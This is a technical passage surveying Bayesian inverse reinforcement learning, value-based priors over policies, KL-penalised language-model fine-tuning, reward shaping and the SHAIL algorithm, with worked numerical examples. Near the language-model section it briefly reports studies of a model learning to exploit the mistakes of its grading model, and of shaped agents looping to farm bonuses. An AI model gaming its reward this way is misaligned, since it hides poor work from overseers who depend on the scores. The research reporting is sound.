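For each state and action, a network gives the mean and standard deviation of the optimal Q-value, together with a short list of numbers called an embedding. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values, in which those with similar embeddings are strongly correlated. The correlations matter because choices reveal differences between Q-values but not their overall level. In the two-action example with independent standard normal priors, the four demonstrations leave the rewards of a and b with a correlation of about 0.4. The difference between the two rewards is therefore less uncertain than their sum, which independent Gaussians could not represent.

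QVIRL needs the distribution of the highest Q-value in the next state to calculate rewards from Q-values. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 approximation. It calculates the exact mean and variance of the maximum of two variables, treats that maximum as Gaussian, then repeats the step with the result and the next variable, and so on. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. A simpler option, using the Q-value distribution of the action with the highest mean, would give a mean of 0 here and, with γ = 0.9, overestimate the reward of the previous step by about 0.5.

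The rewards are now sums and differences of Gaussian variables, so they have a Gaussian distribution too. Training minimises

−(sum of log P(a | s) over the demonstrations) + KL( distribution of rewards ‖ reward prior ).

The reward prior enters the method through the divergence. Because the divergence compares two distributions over rewards, the learner doesn't need to add a determinant for the change of variables.

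P(a | s) is the softmax probability averaged over the uncertain Q-values. It has no exact formula, so QVIRL divides the difference between two mean Q-values by

√(1 + 0.304 β²v),

where v is the variance of the difference, before applying the softmax. For a mean gap of ln 3, β = 1 and v = 2, the probability of choosing a falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

The standard variational loss averages the logarithm of the likelihood, whereas QVIRL's loss averages each action's probability before taking the logarithm, as if the expert drew new Q-values for every choice. A wide distribution over Q-values can then fit mixed choices as well as a single set of Q-values can. In the two-action example, the gap has a variance of 2 under the prior and about 0.8 under the correct posterior, but the Gaussian that minimises QVIRL's loss has a variance of about 1.8. After 400 demonstrations in the same proportions, the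 correct variance is about 0.013, while the loss still gives about 1.5. The discrepancy is much smaller if the expert nearly always makes the same choice.

In continuous environments, the learner can calculate the divergence only for a sample of states and actions. The sample should include some that the expert never visited, since the prior matters most there. The designer must then choose a weight for the divergence, so QVIRL still has a setting like AVRIL's λ.

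### Tests on random grids

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with AVRIL on 100 random grids of 8 × 8 cells. They drew each cell's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and simulated a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2. The learners saw five demonstrations of at most five steps each. The researchers used samples from ValueWalk as the reference posterior. A 90 per cent credible interval is a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100.

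| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Average log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Return when planning with the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Return of the risk-averse policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, even though the researchers had picked its λ to match ValueWalk on ten other grids. Its policy for the mean reward was worse than acting at random.

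QVIRL's good coverage is weak evidence that it learned much from the demonstrations. The true rewards were drawn from the learner's prior, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have covered about 90 per cent of those rewards. Its average log-density would have been about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's. The learner can infer little about most of the 64 rewards from twenty-five actions. With so few actions, the expert also has few chances to choose repeatedly in the same state, so the test would hardly expose the problem with mixed choices.

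The returns are better evidence that QVIRL learned something useful. Its predictions of the expert's actions were less accurate, differing from ValueWalk's by an average of 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.250 for AVRIL's.

### Acting cautiously under uncertainty

A distribution over rewards lets the learner avoid options that might turn out badly. In a small example with one unknown cell, the learner could reach the goal by cutting through that cell or going around it. Under the mean reward, the shortcut had a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2. When the learner planned with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7, so the learner took the detour.

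On the random grids, the risk-averse policies maximised the average return over the worst 10 per cent of rewards in each method's posterior. The researchers then scored the policies using ValueWalk's posterior. Risk aversion raised QVIRL's worst-case return only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered its expected return from 106.4 to 89.6. ValueWalk's worst-case return rose slightly more, from 59.9 to 62.1, and its expected return fell less. QVIRL therefore seems to represent typical rewards better than the extreme ones, which matter most for safety.

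### Larger environments

In the Lunar Lander spacecraft task and a highway driving simulator, QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, IQ-Learn or behavioral cloning, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods needed 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in the highway simulator to catch up.

QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn directly from screen images. With 20 demonstrations per game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn and 19.1 and 597 for behavioral cloning. The differences between QVIRL and IQ-Learn are within the margin of error. QVIRL assigned much higher probability to the expert's actions in new recordings, with an average log-likelihood of −2.09 in Pong against −12.43 for IQ-Learn. But guessing evenly among Pong's six actions would score −1.79 per action,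 so QVIRL's advantage may come mainly from being less overconfident.

The priors for these tasks took considerable work to design. For Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues used a Gaussian process that treats two situations as similar if the actions are similar and the screens have similar image patches, motion and overall layout. They set the weights of these features separately for each game. In Lunar Lander and the highway simulator, the learner adjusted the prior's scales during training, so the prior partly depended on the demonstrations.

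### Untested assumptions

None of the tests used a prior that was clearly wrong. On the random grids, the only mismatch was that the prior did not account for the highest-reward cells always ending the episode. A larger error could matter a great deal. If the true rewards had averaged 2 instead of −1, the prior's 90 per cent interval would have contained only about 74 per cent of them, and 25 demonstrated actions could have corrected this in only part of the grid.

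The experts were also simulated, and in the main tests they followed the softmax model with the same β that QVIRL assumed. A separate experiment varied β, but none of the tests used human demonstrations. Every learner acted in the environment where it had observed the expert, so the experiments provide little evidence about transfer to new environments, where the prior would matter most.

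## Value-based priors over policies

Bayesian IRL infers a reward and then plans with it. A learner that only has to act as the expert does in the same environment can instead estimate the policy directly, using a prior to fill in what the demonstrations leave out. Syed and Schapire build such a prior from the modelling reward, a rough reward function that the designer writes by hand. For the telephone agent, callers and operators both want to finish quickly, so the designer could give higher rewards to states closer to the end of the conversation without knowing how people get there.

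### A prior that rises with value

The modelling reward belongs to a complete MDP with a horizon of H steps, so every policy π has a value V(π), its expected total modelling reward. Syed and Schapire assume that the expert's policy probably has a high value, though not necessarily the highest, and set

log P(π) = α V(π) + constant.

The designer chooses α, which controls how strongly the prior favours valuable policies. With α = 2, a policy whose value is 1 higher than another's has e² ≈ 7.4 times the prior density. Policies with the same value have the same density, however differently they behave. Adding potential-based shaping to the modelling reward doesn't change the prior, because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount.

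Syed and Schapire leave out the constant, so their prior does not integrate to one, and they note that "penalized likelihood" may be a better name for what they maximise. The constant has no effect on the MAP estimate, which is the policy that maximises

L(π) = sum of K_t(s, a) log π_t(a | s) over all steps, states and actions + α V(π).

The first term is the log-likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises, where K_t counts the expert's actions at step t. The second term favours policies that do well under the modelling reward.

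In the two-action example, the designer believes that b is worth 1 and a is worth 0, so a policy that chooses a with probability p has a value of 1 − p. With α = 2, the learner maximises

3 log p + log(1 − p) + 2(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2p² − 6p + 3 = 0, so p ≈ 0.63, compared with 0.75 without the prior. The posterior probability that the expert prefers b rises from 19 to 31 per cent. With 40 demonstrations in the same ratio, the estimate is about 0.74. The log-likelihood grows with the number of demonstrations, N, but the prior term does not, so the prior's effect shrinks roughly as 1/N.

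The effect can also disappear completely. Suppose the expert chose a in all n demonstrations, so the learner maximises n log p + 2(1 − p), where p is its probability of choosing a. With n = 1 the best p is 0.5, so the learner gives half the probability to b, which the expert never chose. With two or more demonstrations the best p is 1, as it would be without a prior. With no demonstrations, frequency counting gives 0/0, but the prior makes the learner always choose b. Likewise, in any reachable state the expert never visited, the learner takes the action with the highest modelled value, given how it will act afterwards.

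### One time step at a time

The objective is hard to maximise because V(π) multiplies the action probabilities of different time steps. Written out in full, it has a term for every possible sequence of states, about 10²⁶⁶ of them for a maze with 900 cells and 90 steps. The usual recursion is much shorter:

V_t(s) = R(s) + sum of π_t(a | s) E[ V_{t+1}(s′) ] over all actions a.

But it still multiplies two unknowns, the policy and the later values, which makes the objective non-concave in general. Suppose a reward of 1 requires the right action at two steps in a row, which the policy takes with probabilities p and q. The value is then pq. A policy with p = q = 0 is worth 0 and one with p = q = 1 is worth 1. The policy halfway between them is worth 0.25, but a concave function would be at least 0.5 there.

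Syed and Schapire therefore improve the policy at one time step while they hold it fixed at all the others. The value is then linear in the remaining probabilities and the log-likelihood is concave, so the best choice is easy to find. An update for step t works as follows:

1. Compute the probability d_t(s) that the current policy reaches each state s at step t.
2. For each action there, compute B(s, a) = α d_t(s) E[ V_{t+1}(s′) ], which measures how much the action adds to the prior term.
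3. Set π_t(a | s) = K_t(s, a) / (λ_s − B(s, a)), and search for the λ_s that makes the probabilities sum to one.
4. Recompute the values of this step and the earlier ones.

If an action the expert never took has a B above this λ_s, the algorithm raises λ_s to that B and gives the action the remaining probability. In the two-action example, B is 0 for a and 2 for b, λ is about 4.73, and a gets 3/4.73 ≈ 0.63 as before. With α = 0, every B is zero and the formula reduces to frequency counting.

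The factor d_t(s) weakens the prior in states the policy rarely reaches. If the choice between a and b came up only half the time, the same four demonstrations would give p ≈ 0.70.

The algorithm works from the first time step to the last and repeats this until the objective stops rising. Each update takes about as much computation as solving the decision problem once, and Syed and Schapire report that a handful of iterations was enough. No update lowers the objective. If every update leaves each action with a nonzero probability, they prove that the policy converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement.

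The algorithm can get stuck at a suboptimal policy, which rules out the hoped-for proof that it always finds the best one. In a small example with no demonstrations, going left earns 0.5, and going right leads to a second choice between 1 and 0. If the random starting policy picks the 1 with probability 0.3, the first update compares 0.5 for left with an expected 0.3 for right, and the new policy always goes left. The second choice then never comes up, so changing it has no effect on the objective, and the search can stop at a value of 0.5 even though 1 was available. A demonstration of going right would prevent this by keeping the probability of that action above zero.

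### Unknown transitions

Calculating V(π) requires transition probabilities. When the designer doesn't know them, Syed and Schapire treat the environment as a second decision-maker and split each step in two. In state s, the agent chooses action a and moves with certainty to an intermediate state (s, a), where the environment chooses the next state s′. The unknown transition probabilities become part of an enlarged policy, which the same algorithm estimates from the recorded counts. A reward of −∞ rules out meaningless combinations, such as the agent choosing the next state directly.

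As a side effect, this prior favours combinations of policy and environment that have high value together, so the learner becomes optimistic about how the environment works. Suppose the policy always takes an action that has led once to a state worth 1 and three times to a state worth 0. With α = 2, the arithmetic is the same as in the two-action example, and the learner estimates the chance of the good outcome as 0.37 instead of 0.25. If an action appears in no demonstration, the learner can assume that it leads to the best possible outcome.

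### Tests in mazes

Syed and Schapire tested the prior in random mazes of 30 × 30 cells, with the start in one corner and a large reward in the opposite one. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of ending in a random adjacent cell. Obstacles filled 15 per cent of the cells and carried penalties that averaged two thirds of the goal's reward. The expert followed a policy that was optimal given both the goal and the obstacles, but the modelling reward included only the goal. The learner's prior therefore favoured paths through obstacles that the expert avoided.

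The researchers also gave every action a duplicate with the same effect, and the expert always used one of the two. Without duplicates, the best action in most states was so much better than the rest that the value-based prior concentrated on a single policy, and the researchers expected it to have no advantage over simpler priors. The duplicates create many different policies of equal value, which suits the value-based prior.

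On average over 50 mazes, the prior made the estimated policy more accurate for values of α spanning three orders of magnitude. The test measured error in the action probabilities, not how much more reward the learner would have earned.

The first competing prior was a Dirichlet prior, which Price and Boutilier had proposed in 2003. It acts like a set of imaginary demonstrations in each state. Syed and Schapire divided α of them equally among the actions that were optimal under the modelling reward. For some settings, this prior was more accurate with little data, but it hurt accuracy as data accumulated. They attribute this to the Dirichlet form, which has to make one policy the most probable and distorts the estimate if the expert follows another policy of equal value.

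Another possible reason, based on the formulas, is that the value-based prior stops affecting the estimate sooner when the expert is consistent. If the expert in the two-action example always chooses a, two imaginary choices of b keep the estimated probability of a down to 0.67 after four demonstrations and 0.95 after 40, whereas the value-based prior with α = 2 has no effect after the second demonstration. The experts in this test always made the same choice in a given state, so the difference would have mattered throughout the maze.

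The second rival, by Henderson and colleagues, adjusts the Q-values of a reinforcement learner so that its best policy moves closer to the demonstrations. It doesn't need transition probabilities, so Syed and Schapire made their own method learn them. With few demonstrations, the value-based prior then did worse than no prior, and it helped only later. Syed and Schapire suspect that poor early estimates of the transitions distorted the values, and the optimism built into the construction may have made this worse. They also caution that Henderson's method may not have been designed for such problems, so its results here are limited evidence of how good it is.

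In a last test, Syed and Schapire replaced the expert's best action with a random one in some states and added noise to all the action probabilities. Each curve averaged results from 50 such experts, ten from each of five mazes. The prior helped less as the experts got worse, but it still improved the estimates when the experts' policies earned about 80 per cent of the optimal value. Syed and Schapire give no principled way to set α, but say it should generally be larger for better experts. A designer who finds it easier to specify how closely the learner must match the demonstrations can impose that as a constraint instead of choosing α.

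### The modelling reward never changes

A learner with a reward prior revises its beliefs about the reward as it observes the expert. In the two-action example, the learner started with a Gaussian prior that put b ahead by 1, and after four demonstrations it put a ahead by 0.34. Under a value-based prior, b is still worth 1 and a is still worth 0 after any number of demonstrations, even though the data outweigh this belief when the learner estimates the policy.

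An error in the modelling reward therefore becomes harmless where the expert acts often but has its full effect where the expert never goes. In the mazes, a learner that infers rewards from recognisable features could conclude that obstacles have low reward and avoid them even in cells the expert never entered. A learner with the value-based prior would go straight through those obstacles, however many detours it had observed elsewhere. It also does not learn an improved reward that it could use to plan in a new environment.

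Demonstrations in one state still affect the estimated policy in others, because the value of an action depends on what the expert does in later states. Suppose again that going left earns 0.5 and going right leads to a choice between 1 and 0. If the demonstrations show that the expert usually takes the 0 at the second choice, going right is worth less than 0.5, and the prior shifts towards going left. Under a Dirichlet prior with separate parameters for each state, demonstrations at the second choice would not affect the estimated policy at the first.

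### Predicting people with a distribution over policies

Syed and Schapire use only the peak of the posterior. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, used the full distribution to predict what people will do next. Their prior has the same form:

p(π) ∝ exp( β J(π) ) μ(π),

where J(π) is the policy's expected discounted return, β plays the role of α, and μ describes which policies are plausible before the reward comes in. They assume that the reward is known.

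The motivation for value-based priors over policies is that people are consistent in their mistakes. Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. A softmax model with a known reward still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones. In the two-action example, with β = 2 and known rewards of 0 and 1, a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses a with probability 0.12, both before and after the four demonstrations. A distribution over policies with a uniform μ predicts a with probability 0.34 before the demonstrations and 0.60 after them.

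Laidlaw and Dragan set μ to a Dirichlet distribution that favours near-deterministic policies, to represent people who usually do the same thing in the same situation. They approximated the prior without human data, using a neural network that turns a random list of 1,000 numbers into a policy. They then sampled 50,000 policies, recorded each one in action, and trained a second network on these recordings alone to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

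They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than chance. The distribution over policies adapted to each player within an episode of about three minutes, and it did nearly as well as behavioural cloning trained on other people's games in the same kitchens.

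Most of the players' recorded actions were to stay put, which complicates this comparison. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the reward and used μ alone as the prior, the predictions were almost as good, mainly because the model kept predicting "stay". Once they excluded those actions, the version without a reward did poorly, so the modelled reward did contribute. The full version still beat Boltzmann rationality, although it was slightly less accurate than cloning. They also trained artificial partners for the game. Those trained with the distribution over policies scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality in every kitchen, but their teammate was a simulated player cloned from human data.

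*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) applies the same density to planning without demonstrations, and shows how it differs from soft-optimal behaviour, in which an agent maximises reward plus entropy. In one example, the agent can finish for a reward of 1 or wait for nothing. After waiting, it faces the same choice again with probability 0.5, and otherwise the task ends. Always finishing has value 1 and always waiting has value 0, so the density gives the policy of always finishing probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. A soft-optimal agent finishes with probability only 0.55, because each return to the choice lets it randomise again, which adds entropy to its objective.

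Tolpin considers only deterministic policies, which would be too narrow for imitation. In the two-action example, no deterministic policy could produce three choices of a and one of b, so every such policy would have a posterior probability of zero.

### The mirror case in language models

In the training of language models, the imitator and the reward exchange roles. Developers start with a model π₀ that has learned to imitate text, and then adjust it with a reward r(x) for each output x, which often comes from a second model trained on human judgements. To keep the new policy π close to the old one, they maximise

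E[ r(x) ] − β KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution as a posterior:

π∗(x) = π₀(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z.

The imitating model is the prior, and the exponential of the reward is the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that π∗ maximizes the objective for whole sequences of states. Writing the objective in terms of π∗ gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π∗). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π∗.

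The two methods are closer than the exchange of roles suggests. For a single decision with N demonstrations and observed frequencies p̂, dividing Syed and Schapire's objective by α gives

V(π) − (N/α) KL( p̂ ‖ π ) + constant.

Both objectives therefore combine a reward with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour. In the two-action example with α = 2, the language-model formula with β = N/α and π₀ = p̂ gives action a a probability of 0.65 after four demonstrations and 0.74 after 40. The value-based prior gives 0.63 and 0.74.

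Syed and Schapire's penalty has weight N/α, which grows with the data, whereas language model developers set the weight β directly. With β fixed at 0.5, the model would choose a with probability 0.29 whether the frequencies came from four demonstrations or from four million. The divergences also run in opposite directions, so a language model cannot learn to produce an output to which π₀ gives zero probability, but the value-based prior can add actions the expert never took. It can't remove an action the expert took, because the logarithm of zero is −∞.

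Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output (or outputs, if several tie), even if the reward is exactly right. They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds the practical reason that the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

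Developers now vary the strength of this prior, and some drop it. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the best strength differs between subjects, and a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing the penalty did not make training less stable. One plausible reason is that a program can check many mathematical answers, so the reward is hard to exploit and developers have less need for a prior to guard against errors in the reward.

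The penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting an unreliable reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on a language model that learned to exploit the mistakes of the model grading it. Evaluation with a stronger grader showed similar exploitation at every weight.

Developers can also replace the prior during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed π₀ with one that is periodically reset to the current policy. Each reset makes the last posterior the new prior and counts the same reward as evidence again. After i rounds, the ideal result is the same as with the original π₀ and a penalty of β/i. In practice, lowering the penalty on this schedule worked better than a fixed β but worse than the resets. The paper attributes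 the resets' advantage to the policy staying close to the good region it had already found.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive a different strength for each problem. They reward the model if at least one of k attempts is correct, and prove that the best policy is the same as under the ordinary objective with

β_eff = β / ( k(1 − p)^(k−1) ),

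where p is the best policy's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With k = 4, β_eff is 250 times β for a problem with p = 0.9 and about a third of β for one with p = 0.1. The prior thus dominates on problems the model already solves and gives way on hard ones.

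## Shaping rewards as an objective under a constraint

A designer using a value-based prior has to choose a strength α, and it is hard to tell in advance how far a given α will pull the learner away from the expert. *Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) lets the designer limit that departure directly. Within the limit, the learner maximises a shaping reward, which encodes rules of thumb such as avoiding collisions. Shaping comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where it has a different purpose, and the kind that is safest there is useless for imitation.

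### Shaping in ordinary reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner often gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and it may take a long time to get there for the first time. Designers can add a shaping reward that gives earlier feedback, such as a bonus for each step towards the goal. They want this reward to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

A carelessly designed bonus can change the optimal policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus for steps towards the goal with no matching penalty for steps away. An agent can then collect bonuses indefinitely by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells. In their 9 × 9 grids, with a discount factor of 0.99, this yields a return of about 2.0, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned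 the task.

Potential-based shaping removes such loops and leaves optimal policies unchanged, but it speeds up learning only if the potential is good. In a grid with a line of lava, agents learned faster when the potential measured the walking distance to the goal around obstacles. Straight-line distance was no better than no shaping, and it more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted extra deaths. Their potential was zero at the goal and in the lava and negative everywhere else, so a step into the lava raised it. Halfway to the goal, that step gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. The discounted sum of shaping rewards over a whole episode is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, but an agent that has just started learning responds to the individual rewards.

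Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what this kind of shaping amounts to. He compared two agents that use Q-learning, a method that moves its estimate Q(s, a) a little after each step, in proportion to the error

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The first agent receives the shaping reward, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error. The second receives no shaping reward, but its Q-values start higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Its higher estimate for s′ adds γΦ(s′) to the error, and its higher estimate for s subtracts Φ(s). The two errors are equal, so the same experience changes both tables by the same amount, and the tables always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, any rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values, such as picking the highest or applying a softmax, gives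 both agents the same action probabilities.

A potential is thus a first guess about values, which experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora notes that if the initial Q-values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial.

### Why potential-based rewards cannot guide imitation

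In Judah and colleagues' setting the learner has no task reward, only demonstrations and the shaping reward. If the shaping reward is purely potential-based, all the potentials between the first state s₀ and the last state s_N cancel, as in the earlier calculation, and an episode's total is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The value of a policy is the average of this total. The policy has no influence on the starting state, so it can affect only the first term. That term disappears under either of two conditions:

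- The episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, so γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero.
- The episode ends, and the designer sets the potential to zero in whatever state it stops, including when it stops because of a time limit.

Every policy then has the same value, −E[Φ(s₀)], so maximising the shaping reward does not favour any policy, and a value-based prior built from that reward would be uniform. The cancellation also requires a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists this as a condition of the classical guarantee and compares twelve families of methods, many of which revise their guidance during training.

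Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example that neglects the second condition. One end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If these potentials are kept when the episode ends, the agent prefers the worse end state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. In imitation, a potential kept at the end would help to choose between policies, because it ranks them by where they finish. But it would then be an ordinary reward for reaching certain end states, and could change which behaviour is optimal.

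This holds for every shaping reward that gives one policy a higher value than another. In a task with no reward, every policy is optimal. Adding the shaping reward makes the lower-valued policy suboptimal, which changes the set of optimal policies. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any additional reward that is not potential-based can lead to suboptimal policies. A shaping reward that informs imitation could therefore do damage if it were wrong, so the learner needs protection against its errors.

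### How SHAIL works

Judah and colleagues' algorithm, SHAIL (Shaped Imitation Learning), gets this protection from the demonstrations. It takes the demonstrations D, a shaping reward and a simulator for trying out policies, but it doesn't need transition probabilities. Its policies share parameters θ across states, with π(a | s) proportional to exp(θ · f(s, a)), where f(s, a) is a vector of features of the state and action. This lets it handle larger problems than Syed and Schapire's algorithm, which treats every state separately.

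The learner looks for the θ that solves

maximise V_s(θ) subject to L(θ) ≥ L∗ − δ.

Here V_s is the expected total shaping reward over H steps, L is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations and L∗ is the highest log-likelihood that any θ achieves. The slack δ is how far L may fall below L∗. Judah and colleagues set it to 0.01 for each demonstrated state-action pair in all their experiments.

With this slack, the geometric mean probability of the demonstrated actions can fall about 1 per cent below the best fit. The limit applies to the total over all pairs, so the learner can lower some probabilities much more than others. With 500 pairs, the slack is 5. If the best-fitting policy gives every demonstrated action a probability near 1, the learner could lower one of these probabilities to 0.007, or seven of them to 0.5 each, and still meet the limit.

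In the two-action example, the slack is 0.04, which lets the probability of action *a* fall from 0.75 to 0.69. With 400 demonstrations in the same proportions, it could still fall to 0.69, because the total slack grows in proportion to the data. Judah and colleagues want the learner to converge to the expert even when the shaping reward is wrong, but a fixed slack per pair allows a small error to remain. Full convergence would require the slack per pair to shrink as demonstrations are added.

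To solve the problem, SHAIL moves the limit into the objective and maximises

V_s(θ) + λ( L(θ) − L∗ + δ ),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, sets the price of departing from the demonstrations. For a fixed λ this has the same solution as a value-based prior with α = 1/λ, but SHAIL searches for λ itself:

1. Start with λ = 1 and maximise the objective. If the resulting policy breaks the limit, raise λ until one meets it.
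2. Use this λ as the upper end of a range and half of it as the lower end.
3. Try the midpoint. If its policy meets the limit, the midpoint becomes the new upper end. Otherwise it becomes the lower end.
4. Repeat step 3, then return the policy with the highest shaping value among those that met the limit.

In the two-action example, λ = 1 already meets the limit, and the search settles near 0.84.

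The search can miss the best permitted policy. Suppose there are only three policies. A has a shaping value of 10 but misses the limit by 1, B has a value of 4 and meets the limit exactly, and C has a value of 2 and meets it with 1 to spare. A has the highest objective when λ is below 4, and C has the highest when λ is above 4. B never has the highest objective, so SHAIL returns C.

For each λ, the learner improves θ by stochastic gradient ascent. It first plays an episode in the simulator. At each step it updates a running record z of how to make its recent actions more probable, and then changes θ in proportion to the reward r it has just received:

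z ← γz + ∇ log π(a | s), θ ← θ + κ r z,

where κ is the step size. With γ = 0.9, an action taken five steps before a reward gets 0.59 times as much credit as the latest action. After the episode, the learner goes through all the demonstrated pairs and makes each one more probable:

θ ← θ + κλ ∇ log π(a | s).

It repeats this cycle many times, from several random starting points, because V_s can have many local peaks.

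### A bound on the error

Judah and colleagues prove that a good shaping reward can reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs. Their proof is for a simplified learner that chooses from a finite set of deterministic policies, including the expert's. The learner picks a policy with the highest shaping value among those that agree with every demonstrated action.

Let e(π) be the probability that π disagrees with the expert somewhere along a random expert trajectory. Let B be the set of policies whose shaping value is at least as high as the expert's, and |B| their number. After N independent demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − η, the chosen policy satisfies

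e(π) ≤ (1/N) ln( |B| / η ).

The proof has four steps:

1. Take any policy with an error above ε. It agrees with one random demonstration with probability below 1 − ε, and with all N with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most exp(−εN).
2. The expert's policy always agrees with the demonstrations, so it is among the candidates. The learner therefore never picks a policy with a lower shaping value, and its choice lies in B.
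3. The probability that at least one policy in B has an error above ε and still agrees with all the demonstrations is at most |B| exp(−εN).
4. Setting this equal to η and solving for ε gives the bound.

Without a shaping reward, the same argument gives a bound with the total number of policies in place of |B|. Suppose there are a million policies and η = 0.05. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 then takes 169 demonstrations without shaping, or 100 if the shaping reward ranks only a thousand policies at least as high as the expert's. Ruling out 99.9 per cent of the policies reduces the number of demonstrations by only about 41 per cent, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of policies. If the expert's policy is the only one in B, the learner needs no demonstrations.

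Shaping cannot make the bound worse, because B is never larger than the full set, but it can make the result worse. Suppose exactly two policies agree with the demonstrations, the expert's and one other. A learner that picks between them at random chooses the expert's policy half the time, but a learner whose shaping reward favours the other policy never does.

The proof also requires the designer to fix the shaping reward before seeing the demonstrations, since otherwise B would depend on the data and step 3 would fail. SHAIL departs from several of the assumptions because it uses probabilistic policies with continuous parameters, allows some slack and may find only a local optimum. The bound explains why shaping can help, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the algorithm as Judah and colleagues ran it.

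### Driving, balancing and handwriting

Judah and colleagues tested SHAIL with simulated experts on three tasks. In driving and cart-pole, they trained each expert on a reward that was more detailed than the shaping reward and hidden from the learner. In handwriting, the correct labels served as the expert.

| Task | What the expert does | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, first expert | Prefers the rightmost lane and follows other cars at a safe distance | Penalties for collisions and for driving on the shoulder |
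| Driving, second expert | Tailgates small cars but not larger ones | The same |
| Cart-pole, first expert | Balances a pole on a moving cart and keeps the cart within 1 unit of the centre | +1 while the pole is balanced, −1 otherwise |
| Cart-pole, second expert | Balances the pole with the cart at position −1 | The same |
| Handwriting | Labels each letter of a handwritten word | −100 for a pair of letters that is rare in English |

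They repeated each experiment 50 times and compared SHAIL with pure imitation, which ignores the shaping reward, and with pure reinforcement learning, which ignores the demonstrations.

With the first driving expert, SHAIL reproduced the demonstrated actions nearly as well as pure imitation did, and it predicted the expert's actions in new trajectories better, especially when it had few demonstrations. Reinforcement learning was at first better than pure imitation on new trajectories, but soon became worse. The results with the other driving and cart-pole experts were similar, and SHAIL also earned more of the experts' own reward.

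In handwriting recognition, SHAIL had no advantage at first. Judah and colleagues believe that the early demonstrations did not include every letter of the alphabet, so neither method could recognise the missing ones, and these errors outweighed everything else. SHAIL's penalty for rare letter pairs could not help it recognise letters it had never seen. Once the demonstrations covered all the letters, pure imitation began to produce rare pairs, and SHAIL became the more accurate method because it avoided them.

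Judah and colleagues tested SHAIL with a shaping reward that conflicted with the expert's behavior. They added a penalty for any tailgating and trained SHAIL to imitate the second driver, who tailgates small cars. SHAIL did worse than with the original shaping reward. It still matched pure imitation on the demonstrated actions, and it did better on new trajectories and earned more of the expert's reward. But the penalties for tailgating larger cars, colliding, and driving on the shoulder were still correct, so the test doesn't show how SHAIL would perform with a reward that is mostly wrong.

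Judah and colleagues also did not compare SHAIL with its closest alternatives, a value-based prior and Bayesian IRL. The pure imitation baseline did not use the simulator, so some of SHAIL's advantage may come from practising in states that the demonstrations did not cover, which other methods with a simulator could also do.

### Learning the price during training

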